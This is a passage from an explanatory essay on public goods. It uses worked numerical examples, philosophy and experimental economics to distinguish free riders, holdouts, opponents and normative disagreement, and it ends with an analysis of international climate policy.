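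The same neighbourhood also has a scheme for keeping gardens and public land tidy, and two tenants refuse to help. Oscar is an opponent because he hates neat gardens. Willie is a holdout because he likes a tidy neighbourhood but would rather live in an ugly one than give up his spare time. Simmons expects the neighbours to accuse Willie of free riding and thinks they would be wrong. Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood all day, enjoys its tidiness about as much as Willie does, yet nobody would order Sam to help.

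On Simmons's view, most citizens have no duty of fair play to pay for the rule of law, national defence or pollution control. These benefits reach people whether or not they do anything to get them, so few citizens can have accepted them in Simmons's sense.

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks that Nozick's examples persuade us only because the goods in them are trivial. If hostile neighbours have announced that they will massacre everyone in a small territory, a resident who skips military service while the others serve is surely a free rider, even though the defence scheme simply sprang up around that resident. Klosko says that people can owe a contribution to a good they never sought if

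- the good is worth what it costs to provide,
- everyone can be presumed to need it for an acceptable life, and
- the scheme shares out its costs and benefits fairly.

Clean air and water in a drought would qualify, but street entertainment would not.

This is a good answer to Nozick, but it leaves a gap. Klosko applies the first condition to the community as a whole and accepts that some individuals, such as soldiers on a dangerous mission, may lose. That resembles the Kaldor-Hicks test more than the Pareto test, though the fairness condition limits the losses. Klosko would also exempt anyone shown not to benefit enough from a particular good, so the fifth member might be free of the obligation but would have to prove it.

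Klosko extends the argument to less essential goods, such as roads. A government that already provides defence may add roads to the package, and a citizen who wants to be excused has to show that the whole package is no longer beneficial or fair. Someone can therefore oppose one policy and still be better off if everyone complies with all of them. Before calling a person an opponent, we need to know whether they are being offered a single project or the whole package.

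### When more effort makes things worse

Opponents of a public good sometimes work against it as well as refusing to pay. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, model two regions competing to host something like an airport, which brings some residents jobs and others noise. Each resident can put effort into helping their own region win or into sabotaging its chances. For each region, the model subtracts sabotage, adjusted for its effectiveness, from helpful effort. When both regions' results are positive, each region's chance of winning is its share of their sum. When both are negative, the region with less net sabotage is more likely to get the airport.

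In equilibrium, at most one person in each region does anything. Suppose that the keenest resident of each region values the airport at 40, the worst-affected resident would lose 15, and a unit of sabotage cancels a unit of help. Each region's keenest resident spends 10, and the regions have equal chances. The other supporters spend nothing and rely on the keenest resident. The worst-affected resident expects to lose 7.5, half of 15, but cancelling the keenest resident's effort would cost 10, so this resident also does nothing.

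If the worst-affected resident would lose 100 instead, the roles reverse. That person spends 25 in each region, the supporters give up, and the regions compete to lose. The milder opponents now leave the work to the fiercest one, so opponents have a free-rider problem too. (For losses between 20 and 80, there is no equilibrium in which everyone settles on a definite level of effort.)

The prediction of one active resident per region is too simple to take literally, because it assumes that each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, even for the resident who cares most. But the model does show that inaction is weak evidence of what residents want. In the first case, supporters who leave the work to someone else and opponents who have given up all put in no effort. Even using the word "sabotage" favors one side, since it implies that the region's aim is to win the airport when some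 residents want the opposite.

The opponents in the airport contest wanted none of the good, but people can also want some of it and still want less than others do. Solar geoengineering, for example, would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, perhaps by releasing tiny particles high in the atmosphere. *A Unifying Theory of Foreign Intervention in Domestic Climate Policy* (Moreno-Cruz and Harding, 2022) explains that one country could do this cheaply on its own, and that countries would prefer different climates. The likely problem is too much geoengineering rather than too little. The economist Martin Weitzman called this "free-driving", because the country that wants the most cooling can choose the temperature for everyone.

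Moreno-Cruz and Harding assume that a country's damage grows with the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, and that its costs grow with the square of its effort. Suppose country A wants 1 degree of cooling and country B wants 2, and each country's damage is half the square of the gap and its cost is a twentieth of the square of its effort. If only B acts, it produces about 1.8 degrees of cooling, which leaves A with a loss of 0.33 and B with a loss of 0.18.

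Suppose A can respond with "counter-geoengineering", which warms the planet. If both countries choose at the same time, B works to cool it by 5.7 degrees and A to warm it by 4.3. The net result is 1.4 degrees of cooling, which is closer to what A wants, but their opposing efforts raise A's loss to about 1.0 and B's to about 1.8. If they had agreed on 1.5 degrees of cooling and shared the work, each would have lost only about 0.15.

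The labels fit badly in this example. B pays for a good that reaches everyone, which would normally count as cooperating, but A would like B to do less of it. A gains from the first degree but loses from any increase beyond it, so A goes from benefiting to opposing as the total rises. An analyst therefore has to ask people how much of the good they want, as well as whether they want it. Moreno-Cruz and Harding treat payments and sanctions as possible responses to free-driving as well as free-riding, though a powerful country can use them more easily than a weak one.

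### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some people refuse to pay because they don't think the project will work. For example, a member might stand to get a return of 0.6 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, but give it only a one-in-six chance of success. The expected return is then 0.1, the same as the fourth member's, so this member will also turn down the full deal. Evidence that raises the estimated chance above one in three would lift the expected return above 0.2 and make the deal attractive. More evidence wouldn't change the fourth member's decision, because that member already knows the project works and doesn't value the result enough.

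Simmons's Oscar has a disagreement of this second kind, because he and his neighbours can agree on exactly how long the grass is. Anomaly describes one of the first kind. Parents in Britain and the United States who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism had a reason to want weaker vaccination rules, which looked to them like a public good. The belief was false, and some children died because their parents acted on it. Anomaly suggests that governments should consider what people would want if their preferences were consistent, stable and reasonably well informed.

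Real disputes often mix facts with values. *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (Klosko, 2014) argues that people sometimes adjust their beliefs, without noticing, to escape an uncomfortable duty. Someone who dislikes regulation, for example, may find it comfortable to believe that humans aren't changing the climate, and may then see no problem that requires cooperation. Evidence is less likely to change a belief that protects a person's values or income.

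Klosko holds that a factual belief without reasonable support doesn't release anyone from an obligation. A sincere pacifist who rejects national defence has a better claim to exemption, because facts can't refute pacifism and it may be central to that person's life. This seems broadly right about obligations, but someone has to decide which beliefs are reasonable, and people who want to enforce a scheme aren't neutral judges. Whether a belief is reasonable makes no difference, however, to predicting behaviour. A member who wrongly thinks the good is worthless will act like a holdout until they change their mind, and a threat designed for free riders won't correct the mistake.

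### Finding out who is pretending

If people who don't want a public good are excused from paying for it, free riders have a reason to pretend they don't want it either. In *The Limits of Government* (1991), David Schmidtz proposed funding public goods through "assurance contracts". Like the pledge that solves a stag hunt, these contracts bind each person only if everyone else pays too. Schmidtz recognised that such a contract would fail if it had to include "honest holdouts", who don't want the good at the price. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, which reviews the book, argues that forcing honest holdouts to pay is no better, because the government then solves the free-rider problem by making people buy something they don't want.

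In another review, Klosko (1992) asks what would stop a person who does want the good from pretending to be an honest holdout. In the five-member example, it depends on what the others do next. If the first three members have a contract that needs all three of them, a pretender wrecks it and gets 20 instead of 36. But two members can still gain by going ahead alone, with 24 each, and then the pretender gets 44. The threat to cancel has to be believable, and in a large society one person's refusal will rarely be enough to cancel anything. Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance among holdouts*, put the general problem starkly. When nobody has much influence over whether the group gets the good, each person can demand the entire surplus, so voluntary provision that pays for itself becomes impossible in large groups. (Economists use "holdout" for these strategic refusers too, but they differ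 from people like Willie because they would take the deal if they had to.)

Klosko (2014) explains why we should trust some refusals more than others. A person who turns down a kidney transplant will normally go without the kidney, so the refusal is probably sincere. A person who turns down national defence loses nothing, because the army will protect them anyway. Klosko therefore proposes an "alternative test", in which people who reject an essential public good must explain how they would manage without it. A pacifist may pass, but a citizen who plans to replace the army with a pistol fails. Klosko admits that passing doesn't guarantee sincerity. The test also favours articulate people, since a well-read free rider can borrow arguments from libertarian anarchists, while a sincere objector who argues poorly may fail.

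Asking people what they would pay is not much more reliable. According to Anomaly, survey answers change with the order of the questions, and some people offer an amount that makes them feel good or sounds like what a good citizen would say. Poorer people also tend to offer less for environmental goods. They may offer little because they are short of money, not because they don't care about clean air. An analyst who uses these surveys to find holdouts will therefore misclassify some poor people who badly want the good.

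Choices with consequences are more revealing than answers to surveys. Two votes would separate the three types, if people voted according to their interests:

| | All pay, or none does? | The others pay and you don't, or none does? |
|---|---|---|
| **Free rider** | All pay | The others pay |
| **Holdout** | None pays | The others pay |
| **Opponent** | None pays | None pays |

The first vote works only if its result binds everyone. If voting no earned an exemption, free riders would vote no too. But a binding vote that identifies people who do not want the good still makes them contribute if they lose.

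A group can instead make exemption expensive. If all five members are due to pay, each of the first three gains only 8 by keeping the tokens, the fourth gains 18 and the fifth 26. An exemption that costs 9 tokens would attract only the fourth and fifth. To deter every free rider, including someone with a return just above 0.2, it would have to cost 16. Countries with conscription have often done something similar by requiring conscientious objectors to do civilian service instead. This reasonably tests whether someone objects to fighting or merely to giving up the time, but it doesn't help a person like Willie, who honestly objects that the scheme takes too much time.

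## When everyone wants an agreement but not the same one

A group can fail to produce a public good even if it has no members like Willie. People may all want the good and be willing to pay for it, but disagree about how much each should pay.

Suppose four households live beside a river that floods. Two have 40 tokens each and two have 20 each. A flood wall would cost 60 tokens and be worth 30 to each household. If the households raise less than 60, they get their tokens back and the wall isn't built. They could share the cost in at least three reasonable ways.

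| | Each richer household pays | Each poorer household pays | Each richer household ends with | Each poorer household ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No wall** | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| **Equal payments** | 15 | 15 | 55 | 35 |
| **Payments in proportion to wealth** | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| **Equal results** | 25 | 5 | 45 | 45 |

All four households prefer each of these rules to having no wall. The group's total is 180 tokens under every rule, so adding up the gains doesn't help anyone choose. If equally rich households pay the same whole number of tokens, 20 different splits leave everyone better off. No household has a reason to cheat under any of them, because if it paid less than its share, it would lose the wall.

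This is a *bargaining problem*, a situation in which everyone prefers any of several agreements to no agreement, but participants rank those agreements differently. Suppose the richer households believe in equal payments and the poorer ones in equal results, and each household pays what its own rule requires. They raise 15 + 15 + 5 + 5 = 40 tokens, which is not enough to build the wall. Each richer household paid 10 too little by the poorer households' rule, and each poorer household paid 10 too little by the richer households' rule. Each pair can accuse the other of defecting and honestly say that it paid its own fair share.

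The four households agree about what the wall costs and what it is worth, but they have a *normative disagreement*, meaning that they disagree about which agreement or contribution rule is fair.

The fourth check is therefore to count the proposed agreements that everyone prefers to having no agreement. An analyst can list the participants' proposals and ask each participant to make that comparison for each one. If no proposal passes, someone loses under every one of them, and the group has holdouts or opponents. If exactly one passes, everyone knows what cooperating would mean. If several pass, "defect" has no fixed meaning until the participants choose one. After that, a household that agreed to pay 20 and pays 10 has defected, whatever it thinks of the other rules.

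### Two friends and two pubs

Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* uses a smaller example. Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together at one of two pubs, the Xavier or the Yggdrasil. Alice likes the Xavier twice as much as the Yggdrasil, and Bob's preference is the reverse. Both like being together ten times as much as being apart.

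| | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to the Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice goes to the Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

If they meet at either pub, neither can gain by leaving, so the game has two Nash equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. Neither friend is tempted to exploit the other, and each knows the other wants to meet, but they can still end up apart. If Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to go to either pub, she expects 11 from the Xavier and 5.5 from the Yggdrasil, so she goes to the Xavier. Bob reasons the same way and goes to the Yggdrasil. Each gets 2, but would have got 10 even by meeting at the less convenient pub.

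Neither pub is the "cooperate" move. If Alice ends up alone at the Xavier, she may feel that Bob has let her down, and Bob may feel the same about her. The assurance that solves a stag hunt wouldn't help, because neither doubts the other's good will. A phone call would help, but they would still have to pick a pub. If they go out every week, Alice might even sit alone at the Xavier tonight in the hope that Bob will give in next time.

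(Game theorists usually call this game "battle of the sexes", after an old version about a man who wants to see football and a woman who doesn't. Demski changed the story because the stereotypes were distracting.)

### Many bargains in one repeated dilemma

Demski claims more broadly that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas have this problem, because people usually play them more than once. Players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating, but the same threat can sustain many other arrangements.

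Suppose the payoffs are the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate in two rounds out of three, but will defect forever if he ever fails to cooperate. If Bob complies, over three rounds Alice gets 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2⅓, while Bob gets 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1⅓. This is a bad deal for Bob, but if he is patient enough he does better by accepting it, because permanent mutual defection would give him only 1 per round. Alice could demand even more, since Bob averages more than 1 as long as she cooperates more than half the time.

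Bob is most tempted to defect in the round just before Alice does, when he could take 3 instead of 2 and also avoid the 0 that is coming. To resist, he has to give each round at least 0.83 times the weight of the one before, compared with 0.5 for equal cooperation. Greater patience therefore makes more deals possible, including more unfair ones.

The general result, known as the *folk theorem*, is roughly that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than they could secure alone. The possibilities include equal cooperation, Alice's deal, its reverse, and even an arrangement in which both players almost never cooperate.

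Suppose Bob expects both players to cooperate in every round, while Alice expects to cooperate in only two rounds out of three. In the third round Alice defects, as her plan allows. Bob sees a breach and retaliates. Alice then sees Bob break the only deal she recognised, so she retaliates too. If both have threatened permanent retaliation, each gets a payoff of 1 in every remaining round. Both wanted an agreement and kept to the one they had in mind, but each has evidence that the other defected.

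In a symmetrical game like this one, most people would side with Bob. Real disputes rarely have such an obviously fair solution. In the flood example, a neutral outsider could defend any of the three rules.

One reader tested Demski's claim on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma and judged that it held for four, including the nuclear arms race. The exception was advertising, because the law restricts what rival companies can say to each other. Doping in sport was a mixed case, because an individual athlete faces something like a prisoner's dilemma, but the sports bodies that set up a testing agency have to bargain over its rules. These are one reader's judgements, and the folk theorem can't show that *most* dilemmas are like this. People who meet once, or who can't see what the others did, may still be in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

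### Taking a poor deal or holding out

Demski points out that someone known to accept every Pareto improvement will be offered only small ones. Bob therefore has a reason to refuse some deals that beat no deal, even though it might seem that a group would make progress by accepting every improvement. One improvement can also block another. If the four households build the wall with equal payments, any later move to equal results would cost the richer households 10 tokens each, so it would no longer be an improvement for everyone.

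If two people with different ideas of fairness each hold out for a perfectly fair deal, they may get nothing. Demski favours a middle course, in which people keep their own standards but don't completely refuse to cooperate when an offer falls short of them.

For example, Alice and Bob have £10 to divide and get nothing unless they agree. Bob thinks £5 each is fair, and Alice thinks she deserves £6. Bob could accept her proposal with a probability of 80 per cent. Alice can then expect only £4.80 from demanding £6, less than the £5 she could have had for certain, so she has no reason to demand more than £5. Bob can expect £3.20, which is better than nothing. If Alice demanded only £5.50, he could accept with a probability of 90 per cent. The pair lose £2 on average in the first case and £1 in the second. The average loss shrinks as their ideas of fairness get closer, but it doesn't reach zero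 while they disagree.

Julian Stastny and colleagues described the same difficulty in machine learning in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), which examined methods for training artificial agents to cooperate. Most earlier tests had used games with one cooperative outcome that every agent could accept. In bargaining problems with several competing cooperative outcomes, typical methods failed when the agents had settled on different norms. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated significantly more, but they still faced the same trade-off as Bob, because an agent that adapts to any norm is easy to exploit. The agents were very simple by today's standards, so the experiments are now of interest mainly as an early demonstration of the problem.

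### Bargaining over treaties

Political scientists had noticed this problem among governments much earlier. Countries that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other, so they can all gain from dividing up the radio spectrum, but each wants a better part of it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied such disputes in broadcasting, telecommunications and satellite observation. He argued that the countries disagreed about which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In his view, they were not stuck, like the players in the prisoner's dilemma, at an outcome that was worse for all of them than some other.

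Krasner explains the results by the countries' interests and relative power, so we should be careful about praising an agreement merely because it is efficient. Every point on the frontier is efficient, including those that give nearly all the gains to the country that could most easily do without an agreement. A government that rejects such a deal may be willing to cooperate on many others.

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly every treaty involves both a choice between possible agreements and a prisoner's dilemma, so he objects to asking which of the two a treaty is. Governments first have to settle which of many possible texts to sign, and then stop one another from cheating on it. The repeated prisoner's dilemma models the cheating reasonably well but the negotiations poorly.

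In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. While they hold out, both are worse off for having no agreement. When one gives in, they begin a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the rewards for cooperating.

Caring about the future makes cheating less attractive, as before. But it also makes holding out more attractive, because a state that wins its favourite deal will enjoy it for years. To see how much, let D be the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deals, L what it loses each year by waiting instead of accepting the worse one, and r the rate at which it discounts the future. Winning is then worth D/r. A state is indifferent between waiting and giving in when

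(yearly rate at which the other side gives in) × D/r = L

so the other side must be giving in at a rate of rL/D. If both states are in the same position, agreement comes at twice that rate, and the average delay is D/(2rL) years.

In Fearon's numerical example, D is 1 and L is 5, so the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, measured against no agreement. Only the discount rate changes in this table.

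| Discount rate | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 year | 63 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 years | 39 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 5 years | 18 per cent |

The more patient governments are, the better they keep a treaty, but the longer they take to sign one. An observer applying the labels could therefore easily mistake a five-year stalemate between two governments for a sign that they are short-sighted or don't want to cooperate.

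Fearon qualifies this result. The table describes the most wasteful equilibrium, and in others one side may give in at once. Real negotiators can also split the difference. If they can make any offer and know each other's costs, the standard models predict immediate agreement. If they are unsure of each other's costs, delay is possible again, because a side can hold out to prove that its costs are low. The theory then allows several equilibria, and patience causes delay in only some of them.

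The historical evidence partly fits this account. Fearon cites Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, who found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the economic negotiations at the 1978 Bonn summit, and other writers who report that the main obstacle was disagreement over who should bear the costs. But governments that expect a treaty to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so a researcher who studies only serious negotiations will find few in which cheating was the main worry.

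Fearon also questions how readily scholars attribute failed talks to deadlock. A government that rejects every offer may prefer no agreement to any agreement, or it may be waiting for a better one. The studies he has in mind include Evangelista's account of the 1950s disarmament talks, cited earlier as an example of deadlock. Fearon thinks the lack of an agreement was harmful in such cases, which suggests there was something to gain from one. If the other side concedes, a government that was holding out for better terms should sign, whereas one that wanted no agreement will find a new objection.

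Tingley considers another way a long future can cause trouble, in which an actor expects its rival to become a stronger bargainer. The rival can't credibly promise not to use that strength later, so the more the actor cares about the future, the stronger its incentive to fight now. The problem here is that the actor doubts any terms will last, not that it is holding out for better ones.

### Which rules unequal groups enforce

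Experiments can show whether people disagree about fair contributions and whether that disagreement stops them from cooperating. Reuben and Riedl used three-player public goods games in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*. In the equal groups, everyone had 20 tokens and a marginal return of 0.5. In the unequal groups, one player had an advantage, either 40 tokens or a marginal return of 0.75. Some of the players with 40 tokens could contribute all of them, while others could contribute no more than 20.

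First, 225 students who were not playing said what each member ought to contribute. For equal groups, 59 per cent said everyone should give the maximum. That share fell to 50 per cent when the richer player could give only 20 tokens, 39 per cent when that player could give all 40, and 31 per cent when one player had a higher return. The researchers then asked what the other two should do if one member gave less than the maximum. For equal groups, 74 per cent of the answers fitted equal contributions. When one player had a higher return, 29 per cent fitted equal earnings, 24 per cent contributions in proportion to returns, and 16 per cent equal contributions. The rest fitted none of the rules the researchers had listed. These students had nothing to gain from their answers, so self-interest can't explain why they disagreed.

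Another 210 students played the game for ten rounds. In some groups, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. The table gives average contributions in tokens.

| | Ordinary players, no punishment | Advantaged player, no punishment | Ordinary players, punishment | Advantaged player, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal group** | 4.2 | – | 16.2 | – |
| **One has 40 tokens, can give 20** | 6.8 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
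| **One has 40 tokens, can give 40** | 7.5 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 28.3 |
| **One has a return of 0.75** | 8.6 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 14.6 |

Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group, whatever people thought was fair. With punishment, about 40 per cent of groups contributed fully in at least half of the rounds, and unequal groups did so nearly as often as equal ones, even though outsiders disagreed about what was fair.

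Reuben and Riedl also estimated from the punishments which rule the less successful groups were enforcing. When the richer player could give only 20 tokens, both kinds of player enforced equal contributions. When that player could give all 40, both enforced contributions of about two to one, in proportion to wealth. But when one player had a higher return, each side punished the other for breaking a rule that the other didn't accept, as the households by the river did. The advantaged players punished the others as if everyone should give the same, and the others punished the advantaged player as if that player should give twice as much.

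Wealth caused less trouble than returns, probably because people with different ideas of fairness could support the same rule. If one player has 40 tokens and everyone gives everything, the pot holds 80 and each player gets 40. Giving everything then produces the largest total, equal earnings and contributions in proportion to wealth. If one player instead has a return of 0.75 and everyone gives everything, that player gets 45 and the others get 30, so anyone who wants equal earnings has to oppose the rule that produces the largest total.

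### When groups can talk it over

Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2015) examined this conflict more closely in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*. Groups of six played 20 rounds, and each member received 20 tokens per round. In equal groups, everyone had a return of 0.3. In unequal groups, three members had a return of 0.4 and three had 0.2, based on their performance in an earlier task. Members couldn't punish one another, but they could send rewards worth three times what they cost the sender. Some groups could also chat before four of the rounds.

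Without chat, contributions were low, averaging 5.4 tokens in equal groups and 7.0 in unequal groups. With chat, they rose to 19.6 in the equal groups, all of which reached full contribution. In the unequal groups, they rose only to 14.0, with high-return members giving 17.3 and low-return members 10.8.

Sixteen of the seventeen unequal groups agreed on a rule and kept to it, but only four chose full contribution. Six had the high-return members give 20 tokens and the low-return members give 5, which left everyone with 30 before rewards. Full contribution would have given the high-return members 48 and the others 24, an average of 36, so these six groups gave up an average of 6 tokens per member for the sake of equality. The remaining six groups chose rules between these two.

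An analyst who defined cooperation as full contribution would count a low-return member who gave 5 tokens as a defector in every round, even though that member was doing what the group had agreed. Giving 5 tokens could be a serious breach in one of the four groups that chose full contribution.

Gangadharan and colleagues find it puzzling that groups didn't contribute everything and then use rewards to compensate the low-return members. This is probably less puzzling than it looks, because the rules capped how much anyone could gain from rewards. By the researchers' figures, that plan would have left everyone with about 43 tokens. Groups in which members gave 20 and 5, and then exchanged as many rewards as were useful, could also reach about 43 each. Compensation would have gained them almost nothing, so the experiment doesn't show that people neglect it when it would help.

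In another experiment, differences in wealth did hinder cooperation. Kingsley (2016), in *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment*, found that punishment raised contributions when members had equal endowments but not when they had unequal ones. When punishment was available, unequal groups also contributed and earned significantly less than equal ones.

The games' different payoffs may explain much of the difference between Kingsley's results and Reuben and Riedl's. In Reuben and Riedl's game, every extra token raises the group's total, so "give everything" is an obvious rule and any shortfall is easy to spot. In Kingsley's, the total is highest when members contribute only part of what they have. Members can reach that total with different combinations of contributions, much as the four households can pay for the same wall under three rules. A player who sees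 someone give less than expected can't tell whether that person is free riding or following another rule.

But inequality doesn't always make it harder to find a rule. In *Inequality and Peer Punishment in a Common-pool Resource Experiment*, De Geest and Kingsley had people draw on a shared resource instead of contributing to one. Punishment reduced overuse more in the unequal groups. The poorer members coordinated on a rule of equal earnings, the richer ones matched them, and punishment reinforced the pattern. The equal groups coordinated less well, punished more and earned less. This casts doubt on the idea that equal members always find the fair rule obvious. Whether members happen to settle on the same rule seems to matter more than how many rules they could defend.

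### Trades between people with different values

Different views of what is fair or desirable can make an agreement possible as well as obstruct it. Suppose two parties in a coalition government disagree about schools and roads. For the first party, getting its way is worth 8 points on schools and 2 on roads, and for the second, the values are reversed. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 8. If both valued the two issues equally, one party could gain only at the other's expense.

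People who disagree about morality can also trade in this way, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls *moral trade*. For example, two donors might have £1,000 each. One cares most about a bird reserve and the other about a village clinic, and neither cares about the other's favourite. Both also want a cleaner river, and each thinks a pound spent on it does 70 per cent as much good as a pound spent on their favourite. If each funds their own favourite, each gets £1,000 worth of what they value. If both give to the river, each gets 70 per cent of £2,000, or £1,400 worth.

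This trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If one donor quietly funds their favourite while the other funds the river, the first gets £1,700 worth and the second gets £700 worth. Once the donors have agreed to fund the river, "defect" is a fair description of backing out, and they can agree on that without sharing any moral principles.

Trade can benefit both donors, but it also creates another bargaining problem because they still have to agree on the terms. The bird lover might propose spending £400 on the reserve and £1,600 on the river. That would be worth £1,520 to the bird lover and £1,120 to the other donor, so both would still do better than without a deal.

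The gains from an agreement can be larger when people are working against each other. If two groups spend equal amounts on opposite sides of a referendum, their efforts may largely cancel out, and both might prefer to give the money to a hospital. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped campaigning. They would also have to watch for people who take up a cause only to be paid to drop it.

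Groups that can't agree on the fairest deal may find it easier to accept an imperfect one for a limited time. Demski warns that people who have struggled to settle on one solution tend to treat any alternative as a threat, and recommends leaving room to move to better ones. The four households could share the costs of maintaining their wall in proportion to wealth for five years and then reconsider. Fearon's model supports this approach because in it states hold out for less time when the deal they are arguing over will not last long. However, a time limit weakens enforcement, because a threat to stop cooperating deters less as the agreement nears its end.

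## Applying the checks to climate policy

The Paris Agreement of 2015 works a little like the temporary deal for the flood wall. Each government sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and submits a new one every five years. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for rich countries. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it, then joined Paris, left, rejoined and left again. Critics have often accused the United States of free riding on other countries' efforts.

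Political scientists disagree about whether free riding is the main problem. On the older view, governments want a stable climate but would like others to pay for it. On a newer view, governments do too little mainly because powerful groups at home would lose if they did more. Both views predict weak climate policies, so we can't tell which is right from weak policies alone.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

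A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Suppose each tonne causes $200 of harm worldwide and a country suffers 2 per cent of that. Cutting a tonne saves the country only $4, so a government that counts only its own citizens won't spend more than $4 on it, though the world would gain from any cut costing less than $200.

Economists built the free-riding account on this gap. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change (2007) described a market failure in which emitters don't pay for the harm they do. Barrett showed in 1994 that if countries are free to stay out of a treaty, few will typically join. William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that willing countries form a "climate club" and put tariffs on imports from the rest. Their arguments apply even to governments that care about the climate, because a government will do too little if its own citizens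 get only a small share of the benefit.

In a simple example, two identical countries each decide how much to cut emissions. When their cuts add up to A, each country gains 60A − A²/2, so the first cuts are worth the most. Cuts of *a* cost the country making them 2a², so each further cut costs more than the last. If each country counts only its own gains, it stops at 10, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. If each also counted the other's gains, it would stop at 15.

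| | Second country cuts 15 | Second country cuts 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **First country cuts 15** | 900, 900 | 738, 988 |
| **First country cuts 10** | 988, 738 | 800, 800 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but a country that "defects" still makes cuts of 10. That is a contribution compared with a world without climate policy, but a shortfall of 5 compared with the best joint outcome. Real governments can also use other baselines, such as emissions in a past year, equal emissions per person, or a country's own target.

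Who belongs to the group is just as disputable. People born in 2080 will bear much of the damage from today's emissions, but they can't take part in the negotiations. If only people alive today count, a comfortable agreement to do very little may not be a defection, much as price fixing looked harmless when only the lysine producers counted.

### Aklin and Mildenberger's challenge

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) looked for evidence of free riding in policy data, archives and interviews with political insiders, and found surprisingly little for such an influential theory. They argue that "distributive conflict", a theory in which climate policy depends on a struggle between winners and losers inside each country, can explain the same record. The two theories seem to make different predictions.

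| | Free riding, as Aklin and Mildenberger understand it | Conflict inside countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Other countries do more** | Governments do more in return | Little direct effect |
| **No treaty restrains free riders** | Governments do little | Governments act where supporters of climate policy win at home |
| **A large country leaves** | Others cut back | Others carry on unless their own politics change |

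The US rejection of the Kyoto Protocol tested the last two rows. In March 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol, leaving it without the world's largest emitter at the time. If governments had been acting only on condition that others did, climate policy elsewhere should have stalled. Other governments kept adopting policies. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, the year Kyoto came into force without the United States.

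Public opinion doesn't look very conditional either. In US surveys that Aklin and Mildenberger cite, over 60 per cent of respondents supported cutting emissions whatever other countries did. That amounts to answering yes to the first two questions about compliance, so these respondents are in harmony rather than a prisoner's dilemma if they also prefer everyone complying to no one complying. Support might be lower if the question mentioned higher fuel bills. People also seem more willing to support sanctions against polluting countries, or to shame them publicly, than to make their own fuel cuts depend on what others do.

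Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) later tested conditional promises directly in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, which reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions. A government's pledges raised support for ambitious policies in other countries only if they were unconditional. Governments that wanted money or technology from abroad won foreign support for it only if they combined their conditional pledges with ambitious unconditional ones. So a promise to act if others do, which ought to appeal to people in a stag hunt, did not raise support by itself. But citizens did respond to some of what other countries promised, so it is a bit too strong to say that climate politics ignores those promises.

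A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The vote looks like a fear of free riders. But a senator who simply wanted to protect coal mines, such as those in Robert Byrd's West Virginia, could also vote for the resolution, since developing countries were unlikely to accept the condition. Aklin and Mildenberger argue more generally that free riding and domestic conflict often produce the same observable behaviour. The resolution also fits a third reading, a bargaining problem in which senators wanted a treaty but thought that developing countries should bear more of the cost.

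As with the disarmament talks of the 1950s, we can check what happened when the others accepted the condition. Under the Paris Agreement, China, India and nearly all other developing countries set targets, and a later US administration withdrew anyway. That counts somewhat against the idea that American opponents were only waiting for others to join. It isn't decisive, because many of those targets were much looser than the rich countries' targets, and the people who withdrew weren't the senators of 1997.

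Aklin and Mildenberger also point out that the idea of free riding doesn't apply to people who deny the shared harm. Politicians who wrongly believe that humans aren't changing the climate see no benefit in other countries' emissions cuts, so they will act like holdouts, or like opponents if those cuts would hurt industries at home.

### Free riding without reciprocity

In their *Comment* on the article, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) identify a weakness in the table of predictions. They argue that standard models of collective action imply neither that governments reciprocate nor that they do nothing without a treaty.

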